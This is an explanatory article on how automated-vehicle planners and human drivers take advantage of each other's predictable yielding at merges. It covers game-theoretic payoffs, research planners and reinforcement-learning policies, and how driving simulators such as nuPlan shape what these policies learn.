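# How automated vehicles and human road users exploit each other's predictable behaviour

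## What does it mean to exploit another road user's predictability?

An automated vehicle (AV) is a vehicle in which software makes the driving decisions, with or without a person on board. AVs share public roads with human-driven vehicles (HDVs), cyclists and pedestrians. When two road users head for the same piece of road, one has to give way, and it helps both to know in advance which one will. This foresight usually keeps traffic moving, but it can also favour one side. Software that has learned that people brake to avoid a crash can steer an AV into gaps that are safe only if somebody brakes, and people who have learned that the software always brakes can move into gaps that are safe only if the AV brakes.

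Merging shows the problem clearly. *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023) traces one real merge between two human drivers from a set of highway recordings. The driver joining from the ramp was ahead of a car in the highway lane but moving much more slowly. The gap in front of the lane car would stay open only if its driver slowed down. That driver could brake and lose a little time, or hold speed and risk a crash. The ramp driver accelerated, the lane driver slowed down, and the ramp car went in first.

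If software drives the car on the ramp, and its training data show that drivers in the lane nearly always slow down, it can go for gaps that a cautious person would leave alone. If software drives the car in the lane instead, and the person on the ramp knows that such cars brake for anything, the person can take those gaps. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) begin *Algorithm exploitation* with a similar scene. They ask readers whether they would let in a driver waiting in a side road, and then whether they would do the same for an empty self-driving car.

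### The terms

The survey *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022) adopts a definition from Markkula and colleagues, under which road users interact when their behaviour can be explained by the possibility that both intend to occupy the same space at the same time in the near future. Two drivers on different arms of a junction with traffic lights usually do not interact, because the light determines who goes.

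The space the ramp driver sees is a gap, and gap acceptance is the decision to enter or refuse it. Traditional models give each driver a critical gap, the smallest gap the driver will accept, usually measured in seconds. *Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) puts it at about 4 seconds for drivers merging from a side road and about 6 seconds for those crossing the traffic. Headway is the time or distance between a vehicle and the one ahead of it. A cut-in is a lane change that ends directly in front of another vehicle. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) searched for cut-ins in data from the cars of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, and measured each gap from the rear bumper of the car changing lanes to the front bumper of the car it cut in front of.

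In dense traffic, the critical gap is a poor guide to what drivers do. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Social Interactions of Merging Behaviors at Highway On-Ramps in Congested Traffic* that drivers on a busy ramp begin to merge even when the gap is below the supposed minimum. They must merge before the ramp ends, so they signal their intention and wait for room to appear. Because they depend on another driver to make that room, it is very useful to know whether that driver will do so. Courtesy here means giving way when one could have gone first, whether from kindness, habit or fear of a crash.

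An AV's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. Engineers can program the policy directly or have the software learn it, for example through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the software tries actions, usually in simulation, receives a numerical reward for the results, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. The survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a trend towards combining such learning with game theory, because human drivers vary so much.

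A planner, the software that decides where the car should go next, also needs a human model, a description of human behaviour that it uses to predict what people will do. Many planners use a one-sided model. Siebinga and colleagues observe that controllers designed for interaction tend to assume that the human driver simply responds to the AV, although in a real merge each driver influences the other. A fixed human model is one that stays the same when the AV's own policy changes.

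People also have a model of how AVs behave, and it can go out of date. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars were known for waiting whenever another car reached a stop sign at the same moment. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reported that by December 2025 the company was trying to make them "confidently assertive". A driver who still expected them to wait would have been relying on a fixed model too.

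### The merge as a game

Suppose each party to the merge must choose to go or yield without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below are invented for illustration. The ramp car's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Lane car yields | Lane car goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Ramp car goes** | 3, 1 | −20, −20 |
| **Ramp car yields** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

The road user who goes first gets 3, and the one who lets the other in gets 1 for getting through a moment later. If both hold back, each gets 0, because both lose time and still have to settle who goes first. If they crash, each gets −20.

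This is closely related to Chicken, the game in which two motorists drive straight at each other and the one who swerves loses face. In Chicken, each player would rather both swerve than swerve alone. In a merge, a driver would rather yield alone than have both yield, because two cars that wait for each other waste time. Merrick and Shafi (2013), in *A game theoretic framework for incentive-based models of intrinsic motivation*, call the game with this preference Leader, and one of their examples is two drivers about to merge from two lanes into one. Most writers on AVs still refer to Chicken, and the difference matters little here because in both games the right choice depends on what the other party does.

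A best response is the action that pays most given what the other party does. Let *p* be the probability that the other party goes. Then

- going pays 3(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, which is 3 − 23*p*;
- yielding pays 0(1 − *p*) + 1*p*, which is *p*.

Going is better when 3 − 23*p* is greater than *p*, which means *p* is below 1/8. Anyone who thinks the other party will yield more than seven times in eight therefore does better by going.

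The calculation is the same for people and AVs. For a person facing an AV that always yields, *p* is 0, so going has an expected value of 3 and yielding has an expected value of 0. For an AV facing a driver who yields 95% of the time, *p* is 0.05, and the values are 1.85 and 0.05. Going is the better choice in both cases. Neither the person nor the AV needs ill will, or even any idea of taking advantage, to choose it. They need only a good enough estimate of *p* and a preference for the larger number.

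The exact figure of 1/8 should not carry much weight, because it depends on the assumed loss from a crash. If that loss is *C* instead of 20, the threshold becomes 3/(4 + *C*), which falls quickly as *C* rises. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, count every payoff in seconds of a person's time, and they expect people to treat a real collision as a loss of something like millions of seconds. With 3 seconds to gain and one million to lose in a crash, going is worthwhile only if the chance that the other party holds course to the end is below about three in a million. People can still push into traffic every day because the other driver sees the move and has time to brake. The chance that a driver holds course until impact is therefore far smaller than the chance that the driver would have preferred to go first.

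The merges that Wang and colleagues studied at a congested on-ramp in China suggest that people give way less than 95% of the time. Once the merging car's front wheel crossed the line, the neighbouring driver in the main lane was "courteous" and left room in 789 cases. In the other 288, the driver was "rude", closed the gap, and passed before the merging car could get in. So about 73% gave way, which puts *p* near 0.27, well above 1/8, and on the illustrative payoffs a car that pushed in regardless would do badly. However, the data come from one site, and the recordings can't show how many of the rude drivers would have braked if the merging car had kept coming. The figure does suggest that a car gains little by relying on the average driver, and more by picking out the drivers who will yield or by moving in a way that makes them yield.

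Siebinga and colleagues have a more basic objection to models of this sort, which treat drivers as rational maximisers who do not communicate. They argue that real merging drivers signal their intentions through speed and position, and act when the risk feels too high rather than maximising payoffs. This is a good reason not to read the table as a forecast of how two people will behave. It weakens the threshold less, because only the party who goes has to compare payoffs for going to be a best response. The other can yield out of habit, which is easier to rely on than a calculation. Leaving out communication is a bigger problem for the threshold, because a car that edges forward changes *p* as well as estimating it.

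### What the yielding party loses

The party who always gives way does rather well compared with what it would get in the game's mixed equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing its own alone, and this game has three. In two, one party goes and the other yields, and they differ only in which party gets the payoff of 3. In the third, the mixed equilibrium, each party goes with probability 1/8, which leaves the other indifferent between going and yielding. Each then expects a payoff of just 1/8. Both wait in 49 encounters out of 64, one gets through first in 14, and they crash in 1.

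A road user who reliably yields to one who reliably goes gets a payoff of 1, eight times the 1/8 each would get in the mixed equilibrium. Together the two get 4, compared with 1/4 in the mixed equilibrium. There would be no reason to object to this if the only aim were to get cars through the junction.

The complaint must be about something else, most likely fairness. If the two took turns going first, each would average 2, so the one who always yields gets 1 less than that at every meeting and the other gets 1 more. The same pattern appears in the recurring example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), in which a hiker stranded in a desert buys one bottle of water for $1,000. The hiker is better off than with no sale but worse off than with a fair one. Most philosophers still count the sale as exploitation because the seller takes too much of the gain from the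 trade.

The other ground for complaint is risk. A driver gets the full payoff of 1 only by yielding every time. One who yields 95% of the time to a car that always goes has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.05, which is worse than the mixed equilibrium. With these payoffs, a driver has to yield about 96% of the time to do better against such a car than at the mixed equilibrium. The car's expected payoff is still 1.85, so its policy looks good if only that payoff is counted, even though the driver expects a loss from occasional lapses of attention that courtesy can't rule out.

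### Telling exploitation from adaptation and coordination

To exploit another road user here means to act on their predictable courtesy to gain at their expense, compared with what right of way or ordinary practice would give. The term implies no judgement of character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody condemns a chess player for exploiting a weakness in the opponent's defence. A planner that maximises a reward has no more malice than a chess program.

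Coordination and behavioural adaptation look much like exploitation from the roadside. Coordination is matching one's action to the other road user's so that both avoid an outcome neither wants. Behavioural adaptation is a change in how people act because a new system is present, whatever their motive. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) uses the term for any difference between how drivers treat AVs and how they treat each other, including possible changes in yielding, gap acceptance and acceleration. A driver who follows an AV more closely because it brakes smoothly has adapted, even if nobody is worse off. The categories overlap, since a person who learns to cut in on AVs has adapted and may also be exploiting them.

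Motive is a poor test of exploitation because it is so hard to observe. Alhuraish and colleagues found that drivers accept shorter gaps in front of Waymo's cars than in front of human-driven vehicles, and they offer two explanations that could both be true. Some drivers may take the shorter gap on purpose, knowing that the automated vehicle will yield. Others may have come to feel, without thinking about it and perhaps correctly, that a short gap in front of such a car is safe. Measuring the gap cannot distinguish between these motives. A more useful test is who gains and who loses, and relative to what baseline.

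The gain is usually easy to identify, because somebody got through sooner. The loss is harder to identify, especially when the one who yields is a machine. An AV has no interests of its own, but its passengers and the people queuing behind it lose time, and its operator loses money if the delays add up. The payoff table leaves out the people in the queue. Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, told Bindley that cars which are too passive become disruptive. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) describes the extreme case, in which pedestrians push in front of an AV at every encounter and it makes no progress. If nobody loses anything, as when a driver slips into a gap that an AV had left open and the AV never has to slow down, the driver has adapted to the AV's behaviour but has not exploited it.

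Right of way provides a baseline for judging whether one road user is exploiting another's predictability. Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2021), in *A taxonomy of strategic human interactions in traffic conflicts*, sort what people do at junctions and roundabouts by whether the party with priority claims it or gives it up, and whether the party without priority goes anyway. They describe a pedestrian on a crosswalk who keeps walking at a steady pace while a turning car edges forward. The pedestrian may well be counting on the driver to stop, but this reliance is not exploitation, because the pedestrian gains nothing beyond what the rules already gave. A driver who edges forward because pedestrians usually stop is in a different position, because the driver gains a turn that belonged to someone else.

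Custom often departs from right of way, so right of way alone can't settle whether one driver has exploited another. Suppose the lane car has priority, but the ramp car goes first, counting on the lane driver to slow. Under the rules, the lane driver should have got 3 but got 1, a loss of 2. If turn-taking is the standard, the loss is 1. If the standard is custom on a congested ramp where nearly three drivers in four let a merging car in, the lane driver has lost nothing, having given only what drivers there ordinarily give. Anyone who claims exploitation therefore needs to state the baseline. Custom is the most lenient of the three, but even by that standard a car takes more than drivers ordinarily give if it singles out those most likely to brake or enters gaps so short that they must brake hard.

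## How does a car's planner come to take advantage of drivers who give way?

A planner can take advantage of drivers who give way only if it models how they react to the car. Older planners had no such model. They predicted where other vehicles would go and looked for a path that stayed clear of them, which, as Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) argue in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, tends to make a car defensive and its behaviour hard to interpret. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, lists some of the predictions in use: other drivers would hold their speed, follow one of a few known paths, or stray from their course by no more than a fixed amount. None of these depends on what the AV does, so the planner predicts the same behaviour from a driver in the next lane whether the AV edges towards the line or stays where it is.

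### Why staying out of the way stalls

Planning around a forecast of what other cars will do works well enough on an open road, but in a queue it can leave the car with nowhere to go. *Driving in Dense Traffic with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Saxena, Bae and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated road on which an AV has to change lanes before its own lane runs out. The other cars are 4 metres long and start with gaps of 0.5 to 3 metres between them. Even the largest gap is too short for a 4-metre car, so unless somebody makes room there is no safe path into the lane, and the planner's best option is to stay put. A more accurate forecast does not help if it correctly predicts that the queue will stay closed. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

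Saxena and colleagues tested such planners using model predictive control (MPC), in which the software plans a few seconds ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Each plan covered 6 seconds and assumed that the other cars would keep their current velocity. If the software predicted a collision, the car braked fully. The two best settings succeeded in only 18% to 36% of trials, depending on the traffic. When the software checked only a small part of each path, the car drove into people, and when it checked most of the path, the car froze. The engineers could trade one failure for the other, but the planner could not represent a driver making room.

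### A planner that expects the driver to respond

Sadigh and colleagues changed what the planner predicts. In their method the driver's behaviour is no longer a fixed path. It is a response to the car's plan, and the car chooses its plan with that response in mind. In simplified notation, the planner solves one optimisation inside another:

â = arg max over *a* of Rₐ(*x*, *a*, ĥ(*x*, *a*))

ĥ(*x*, *a*) = arg max over *h* of Rₕ(*x*, *a*, *h*)

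"Arg max" means the choice that makes the quantity after it as large as possible. The symbols are:

- *x*, the present state of the road, including the position, heading and speed of both cars;
- *a*, a candidate plan for the AV, meaning its steering and acceleration over the next few time steps;
- *h*, the driver's steering and acceleration over the same steps;
- Rₐ, the AV's reward, added up over those steps;
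- Rₕ, the driver's reward, added up in the same way;
- ĥ(*x*, *a*), the driver's predicted best response to plan *a*;
- â, the plan the AV adopts.

For each plan it considers, the planner predicts how the human driver would respond, then scores the plan by the outcome for the car. It carries out the first step of the highest-scoring plan, then repeats the process.

Sadigh (2020), in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes the interaction as a leader–follower game in which the AV moves first and the driver adjusts. This is a simplification. The full game, in which each side tries to influence the other, would be far too slow to solve on the road, and people do not seem to solve games of that kind while driving anyway. In the simplified game, the predicted driver knows the AV's plan for the next few moments, takes it as given and chooses the best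 response. The model therefore leaves out drivers who hold their speed to make the AV back off. Sadigh accepts in the thesis that the model would not work well in adversarial situations, but defends it as good enough for everyday ones.

Sadigh and colleagues estimated the driver's reward, Rₕ, by inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with recorded behaviour and finds a reward that would explain it. They wrote Rₕ as a weighted sum of five features: distance from the edges of the road, distance from the middle of the lane, speed relative to the limit, heading along the road, and closeness to the other car. They assumed that drivers choose well but not perfectly, so that the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its reward. A path worth one point more is therefore about 2.7 times as likely. The algorithm searches for the weights that make the recorded driving most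 probable.

The recordings came from one person driving in a simulator among automated cars that followed precomputed routes. Those cars could not react, so the person always had to be the one to avoid a crash. Weights fitted to such driving will probably describe someone who gets out of the way. The planner then keeps these weights fixed, so it has a fixed human model in the sense defined earlier, and any error in the model carries over into how the car expects people to behave.

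### Why cutting in emerges without being programmed

To improve its plan, the software asks how the car's reward changes when the plan changes slightly:

dRₐ/d*a* = ∂Rₐ/∂*a* + (∂Rₐ/∂*h*)(∂ĥ/∂*a*)

The first term is the direct effect of the car's own movement. The second is the indirect effect of the car's plan through the driver's behaviour. It equals how much the plan changes that behaviour multiplied by how much the car gains per unit of change. A planner that treats the driver as a moving obstacle sets the second term to zero.

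Sadigh and colleagues obtain ∂ĥ/∂*a* from the driver's reward. At the driver's best response, a small change in *h* brings no further gain. That must remain true after the AV alters its plan a little, which fixes how far the response has to shift:

∂ĥ/∂*a* = −(∂²Rₕ/∂*h*²)⁻¹ (∂²Rₕ/∂*h*∂*a*)

The last factor measures how much the AV's move raises the value of braking to the driver. The inverse factor scales this effect according to how sharply the driver's reward falls away from its maximum.

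A toy example with invented numbers illustrates the effect. Let *a* be how far the AV noses into the lane and *h* how hard the driver brakes, each between 0 and 1. Braking makes room for the AV, but nosing in carries some risk, so let the AV's reward be Rₐ = *h* − *a*²/2. Braking removes the danger to the driver but has its own drawback, so let the driver's reward be Rₕ = −*a*(1 − *h*) − *h*²/2. The driver's best response is then *h* = *a*. If the planner treats *h* as fixed, nosing in only lowers its reward, so it chooses *a* = 0. If it instead substitutes *h* = *a* into its reward, it maximises *a* − *a*²/2 and chooses *a* = 1, and the driver brakes fully. The AV's reward rises from 0 to 1/2, and the driver's falls from 0 to −1/2.

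A car can cut in without being programmed with a rule to do so, because its planner scores plans on the car's progress and predicts that the other driver will brake to avoid a crash. The planner uses the driver's loss only to predict the braking and doesn't subtract it from the car's score.

The same thing happens in the full simulations. In a poster by Sadigh and colleagues, a car that treats the human driver as a moving obstacle merges behind, while one that anticipates the driver's braking merges ahead. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) is mainly about a reward term that penalises inconvenience to other people. Without that term, the car moves in leaving a small gap, and the driver has to brake.

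### What happened with real drivers

Sadigh and colleagues tested the method in three scenarios with ten people, all licensed for at least two years, who drove with a steering wheel and pedals in a simple top-down simulator. In the control condition, the AV's reward resembled the reward learned for human drivers, so the AV avoided collisions and kept up its speed. In the experimental condition, the researchers added a term that rewarded the AV for having some effect on the person.

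In the first scenario, the added term penalised the AV for the square of the person's speed. The AV moved in front and people slowed down, so their squared speed was significantly lower than in the control condition (F(1,160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001). In the second, the AV straddled two lanes to push the person into a third lane, and people moved left or right depending on which side the reward favoured (F(2,227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001). In the third, at a junction, the AV backed up slightly and significantly more people went first (χ²(1,129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001).

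These effects are unlikely to be due to chance, but the statistics do not show how large they are, and ten people in a top-down simulator provide limited evidence for predicting traffic. People moved in the intended direction, though not exactly as the model predicted.

A further limit, more important for the question of exploitation, is that the cut-in these ten people experienced came from a reward for slowing them down. The study therefore shows that people brake when a planner of this kind expects them to. The evidence that a car rewarded only for its own progress will cut in comes from the simulations, not from tests with human drivers. Whether the planner cuts in or gives way depends on its reward. In the third scenario, the same method produced something close to courtesy, as the car backed up to let the person through.

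A single learned reward cannot describe all drivers. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) extended the method so that the car works out what type of driver it has met. The software holds a probability for each of several types, such as attentive and distracted, and updates it after each thing the driver does. Its reward includes a bonus for reducing its own uncertainty, so the car tests drivers with small moves, such as inching into a junction or nudging towards a lane. If the driver reacts, the car goes ahead, and if the driver seems distracted, it can withdraw. The car can also use these moves to find out who will yield. In the study, this testing identified drivers much better than passive watching did, and made the car more efficient.

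### Learning to push without a model of the driver

Sadigh's planner uses an explicit model of what drivers want. A policy trained with model-free reinforcement learning has no such model, but it still comes to depend on drivers giving way if the drivers in its simulator do so, whether or not anyone wrote that assumption down.

Saxena and colleagues trained a policy of this sort on the crowded road described above. It takes in the positions, speeds and headings of vehicles up to 50 metres ahead and behind, the car's own motion and the distance to the dead end, and it outputs changes in acceleration and steering. The car is rewarded for being in the target lane, keeping to a desired speed, driving smoothly and finishing before the road runs out. Once trained, it repeatedly probes the target lane until it finds a place to move in.

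It succeeded in 87% to 90.5% of trials in steadily moving traffic and in 80% to 87% when half the other cars stopped and started at random. In successful merges, the AV's closest distance to another vehicle averaged 0.30 to 0.38 metres. Failures included collisions, running out of road and running out of time, and Saxena and colleagues say they cannot guarantee collision-free driving.

The simulated drivers explain part of this success. Each driver's cooperativeness set its chance of slowing for a vehicle at the edge of its view, but Saxena and colleagues made every driver cooperate fully with a vehicle directly in front. Even an aggressive driver was therefore certain to yield after some point in the manoeuvre, and a policy trained over many attempts could be expected to find that point. This may be why the success rate fell only from 90% to 87% in steady traffic when aggressive drivers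 replaced cooperative ones. By contrast, the success rate of a rival planner that combined MPC with a neural network's predictions fell from 99% to 81% in the stop-and-go traffic, on an easier definition of success.

Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019) made the search for a courteous driver explicit in *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic*. Their AV merges from a ramp onto a main road, where the cars already on it have priority. Each simulated driver has a cooperation level *c* between 0 and 1, and makes room only if the AV's time to the merge point is less than *c* times the driver's own. At *c* = 1, the driver yields whenever the AV would get there first. At *c* = 0.5, the driver yields only if the AV would take less than half as long, and at *c* = 0 the driver ignores the AV until it is in the lane.

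The AV cannot observe *c* directly. It starts with a probability that each nearby driver is cooperative and updates it by Bayes' rule, comparing what the driver did with what a fully cooperative and a fully uncooperative driver would have done. If the probability is 50% and the driver then slows down in a way that is four times as likely from a cooperative driver as from an uncooperative one, the probability rises to 80%. The learned policy takes these probabilities as input, along with positions and speeds. In an example from Bouton and colleagues, the AV slows as it approaches the queue, detects a cooperative driver after 13 seconds, and merges in front of them.

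They ran each policy in 1,000 dense-traffic scenarios:

- A learned policy that saw only positions and speeds collided in 2% of them.
- Adding the estimate of cooperation cut this to about 0.6%, roughly the figure for a policy given the true cooperation levels.
- A search-based planner that assumed everyone would cooperate was the fastest, but collided much more often.
- The same planner, assuming that nobody would cooperate, was the slowest and ran out of time most often.

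Predicting which drivers would yield made the car safer as well as quicker, which is the best argument for such methods. A car that pushes in front of everyone is more dangerous than one that predicts who will yield.

Training also reproduced the freezing problem. When Bouton and colleagues started training the policy in dense traffic, it learned to wait forever at the end of the ramp, which avoids every collision. They had to begin with lighter traffic so that the policy experienced successful merges before the road filled up. The training had to teach the car to rely on other drivers, because otherwise it did not merge.

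### Does self-play remove the need for courteous partners?

If a policy depends on the drivers it trained with, one remedy is to train it with drivers who do not always yield. In self-play, the other vehicles run current or earlier versions of the policy being trained. Tang (2020), in *Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play*, applied self-play at Apple to a zipper merge, where some cars need to move left while others need to move right over the same short stretch of road. Tang warned that if the scripted cars always yield to a merging vehicle, the policy will exploit them by becoming "ultra aggressive", which could be dangerous among drivers who do not yield.

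Tang reports a rise in successful merges from 63% to 98%, but the traffic changed as well as the driver. Scripted cars merged successfully 63% of the time among other scripted cars, while the final policy reached 98% in traffic made up largely of self-play cars. Tang's other results allow a fairer comparison.

| Policy controlling the car | Success among scripted cars only | Success when half the cars are learned |
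|---|---|---|
| Scripted rules | 62.8% | not reported |
| First learned policy, no self-play | 94.8% | 77.2% |
| After one round of self-play | 96.0% | 91.2% |
| After two rounds of self-play | 93.2% | 94.8% |

Most of the improvement over the scripted rules came before self-play began, but self-play made the policy more robust. The first learned policy had adapted to the behaviour of scripted cars. When cars running the same policy replaced half of the scripted ones, its success rate fell by nearly 18 points and its collision rate rose from 4.0% to 12.4%. Two rounds of self-play restored the success rate and reduced the collision rate in that mixture to 4.8%. The later policies also yielded, overtook and used their turn signals.

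That removes the reliance on partners who always give way, but each learned car in Tang's simulation could still rely on the others to brake when the alternative was a crash, because they all had the same reward, with a large penalty for collisions. The cars also learned their habits from one another, and a population of such cars can settle on a working convention about who goes first that differs from the one people use. The experiment did not test whether the cars' convention matched people's, because no person took part.

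Schester and Ortiz (2024), in *A Systematic Study of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made yielding even less reliable. In their ramp simulation, each traffic car follows one of three policies, chosen afresh in every episode: constant acceleration, random acceleration, or a learned policy that reacts to avoid a crash. Only about a third of the traffic cars therefore respond to the merging car, which controls its speed but not its steering and must often merge without others making room. They report nearly ideal performance compared with idealised controllers. A policy trained this way has less to gain from pushing in, though the gap between traffic cars in their test is 0.8 seconds, which is tight but much larger than in Saxena's queue.

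Research on influencing drivers has continued, with more attention to its side effects. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) still treat nudging into a lane as a useful way to get drivers to make space, but warn of cars that repeatedly merge in front of people. In their experiments, game-theoretic planners slowed drivers at first but lost that effect as the same drivers met them again. An earlier version, *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022), reports that people at a roundabout rarely yielded to the AV in the first place, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way. The assertiveness that Bindley reported in Waymo's cars on public roads could come from any of these methods, or from a few adjusted settings, so it does not show how much their planner relies on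 people braking.

### What the rewards leave out

The rewards used to train the merging policies of Saxena, Bouton, Tang, and Schester and Ortiz don't count the time other drivers lose or the braking they do because of a merge. Other people affect the reward only when there is a risk of hitting them, and the researchers chose how much weight to give that risk.

Suppose a car must either attempt a merge or never merge and score nothing. If success adds *S* to its score and a collision subtracts *C*, attempting the merge has the higher expected score as long as the chance of a collision is below *S*/(*S* + *C*). This threshold leaves out smaller reward terms and the value of arriving sooner, but it shows how widely the published rewards differ.

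| | Reward for merging | Penalty for collision | Break-even chance of collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouton and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Tang | 100 | 500 | 17% |
| Schester and Ortiz, at-fault collision | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1% |

The trained policies collided far less often than the first two thresholds would permit, because the simulated drivers usually gave way and the policies found better moments to go. This is reassuring only as long as drivers keep yielding. The thresholds are also far higher than the risk of a real crash that a person would accept to save three seconds, which the earlier estimate put at a few in a million. Bouton and colleagues say that their policies would need a separate safety mechanism before use on a road.

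### Human drivers merge this way too

One could reply that all this is ordinary driving. People on a crowded ramp edge forward, watch for someone who hangs back, and pull in front of that person. Saxena et al. and Bouton et al. both present their policies as giving AVs a skill that people already have. A car without it blocks the ramp for everyone behind. Sadigh (2020) adds that planners that account for their influence on human drivers are safer and more efficient in many settings.

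The reply is right about much of this behaviour. The test set out earlier compares who gains and who loses against a stated baseline, and it applies to people and software alike. If the baseline is right of way, the main-road driver in Bouton's simulation loses something at each merge, but would lose just as much to a human driver. If the baseline is custom, a car that signals, edges over and enters once a driver has opened a gap takes the kind of gap that nearly three in four drivers gave at the congested ramp in China. If people do the same thing in the same place with the same effect on others, it would be arbitrary to call it exploitation only when software does it.

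A planner that pushes in could still be worse than a human driver who does, for three reasons. First, a human driver shares the risk of a bad merge, whereas the planner weights a crash by whatever penalty its reward function assigns. Second, human drivers switch roles, so someone who pushes in from the ramp today may let another driver in from the main lane tomorrow. The policies of Saxena and Bouton were trained only as the car that needs a gap, so they had no chance to learn to offer one, while Tang's cars did learn to yield. Third, one pushy human driver is a small part of anyone's commute, but a company can install the same policy in thousands of cars, and the drivers most willing to make room would meet it repeatedly.

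Two measurements would settle whether a particular AV takes advantage of drivers who give way: how hard other drivers brake after it merges, compared with after human drivers merge at the same site, and how often it lets others in when it is the one in the lane. Saxena, Bouton and Tang all measured success and collisions, and Saxena and Bouton also measured time, but none of them reported how hard the other cars had to brake.

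## How far can a planner trust its prediction that people will yield?

A planner that pushes into traffic relies on an estimate of how likely the other driver is to yield. With the payoffs used earlier, going first is better only if that probability is above 87.5%, so an estimate of 95% leads to the wrong decision if the true figure is 70%. The estimate can be too high because simulated drivers yield more readily than real ones, because recorded drivers yielded by choice and not under pressure, or because the planner's model of what drivers want is wrong.

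### Simulated drivers who brake for whatever is in front

Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, present nuPlan, a widely used benchmark built from 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Each test starts from a recorded moment, gives the planner control of one car and simulates what follows. The other cars can replay their recorded movements, but they may then run into the planner's car if it departs from what the original driver did. To reduce these false collisions, nuPlan can instead make them follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule that sets a car's acceleration:

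acceleration = a[1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (g/s)²]

g = s₀ + vT + vΔv/(2√(ab))

The symbols are:

- v, the car's speed, and v₀, the speed its driver wants;
- s, the gap to the vehicle ahead, and g, the gap the driver wants;
- s₀, the smallest gap the driver wants even at a standstill, and T, the desired headway in seconds;
- Δv, how fast the car is closing on the vehicle ahead;
- a, the maximum acceleration, and b, a comfortable rate of braking.

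Suppose a car is moving at 8 metres per second and its driver wants to do 10, with a standstill gap of 4 metres, a headway of 2 seconds and a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s². If the vehicle ahead is 30 metres away and moving at the same speed, the rule gives a gentle acceleration of 0.15 m/s². Now an AV in the next lane edges towards the line. The rule has no term for a vehicle in the next lane, so the car continues to accelerate. Once the AV is in the car's lane, 8 metres ahead and moving at the same speed, the rule makes the car brake very hard, at 5.7 m/s².

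Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, describe the same pattern in nuPlan and warn that planners can exploit it. A policy trained by trial and error among IDM cars would learn that edging over achieves nothing, while a completed cut-in always makes the car behind brake. IDM cars never close a gap to keep somebody out, whereas more than a quarter of drivers did so on the congested ramp in China. The benchmark's score does little to discourage such cut-ins, because it covers at-fault collisions, time to collision, progress, traffic rules and the comfort of the AV's own passengers, but not how hard other drivers had to brake.

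The rule can also make simulated drivers less cooperative than people. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) shows a junction where an IDM car always forces its way through because it does not respond to the planner's car, whereas the paper's learned drivers yield as people do. IDM traffic therefore yields too readily to a car already in the lane but does not yield to one still trying to enter it. Pedestrians and cyclists in nuPlan only replay their recorded movements, since Karnchanachari and colleagues considered them too uncooperative to model easily. A planner therefore cannot learn from nuPlan that pedestrians will stop for it.

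### How scores change when the simulated drivers learn from people

Planners that rely on the way IDM cars behave should score lower when the cars around them drive more realistically. Hagedorn and colleagues replaced the IDM cars with cars controlled by SMART, a model trained on recordings to predict each vehicle's next movements. Peng and colleagues built nuPlan-R, in which the cars that interact most with the planner's car are controlled by a diffusion model, a neural network that generates movements by gradually removing noise. Both teams used nuPlan's set of hard scenarios, which are scored out of 100.

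| What controls the test car | From IDM to SMART traffic | From IDM to nuPlan-R traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of the human driver | 69 → 64 | 69 → 86 |
| IDM (rules) | 62 → 55 | 62 → 57 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 76 → 74 | 75 → 67 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules and learning) | 76 → 72 | 76 → 67 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 68 → 63 | 69 → 76 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 59 → 58 | 60 → 73 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 43 → 41 | 43 → 46 |

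In nuPlan-R, the two PDM planners fell from the top two places to third and fourth, behind Diffusion Planner and PlanTF. On randomly chosen scenarios, however, the order of all eight planners stayed the same. Peng and colleagues conclude that rule-based planners may have benefited from the simplicity of IDM traffic. Rule-based planners also lose points with SMART, but so do the learned planners in the table.

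The first row may help explain the disagreement. Repeating exactly what the human driver did scores 86 in nuPlan-R traffic but only 64 in SMART traffic, so nuPlan-R probably stays closer to the original recording. In nuPlan-R, only the cars that interact most with the planner's car respond to events, and the rest replay the recording. This favours planners that imitate recorded drivers. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) adds that some of nuPlan's measures penalise any departure from the human driver's recorded path, however good the driving. This would explain part of the change in both studies.

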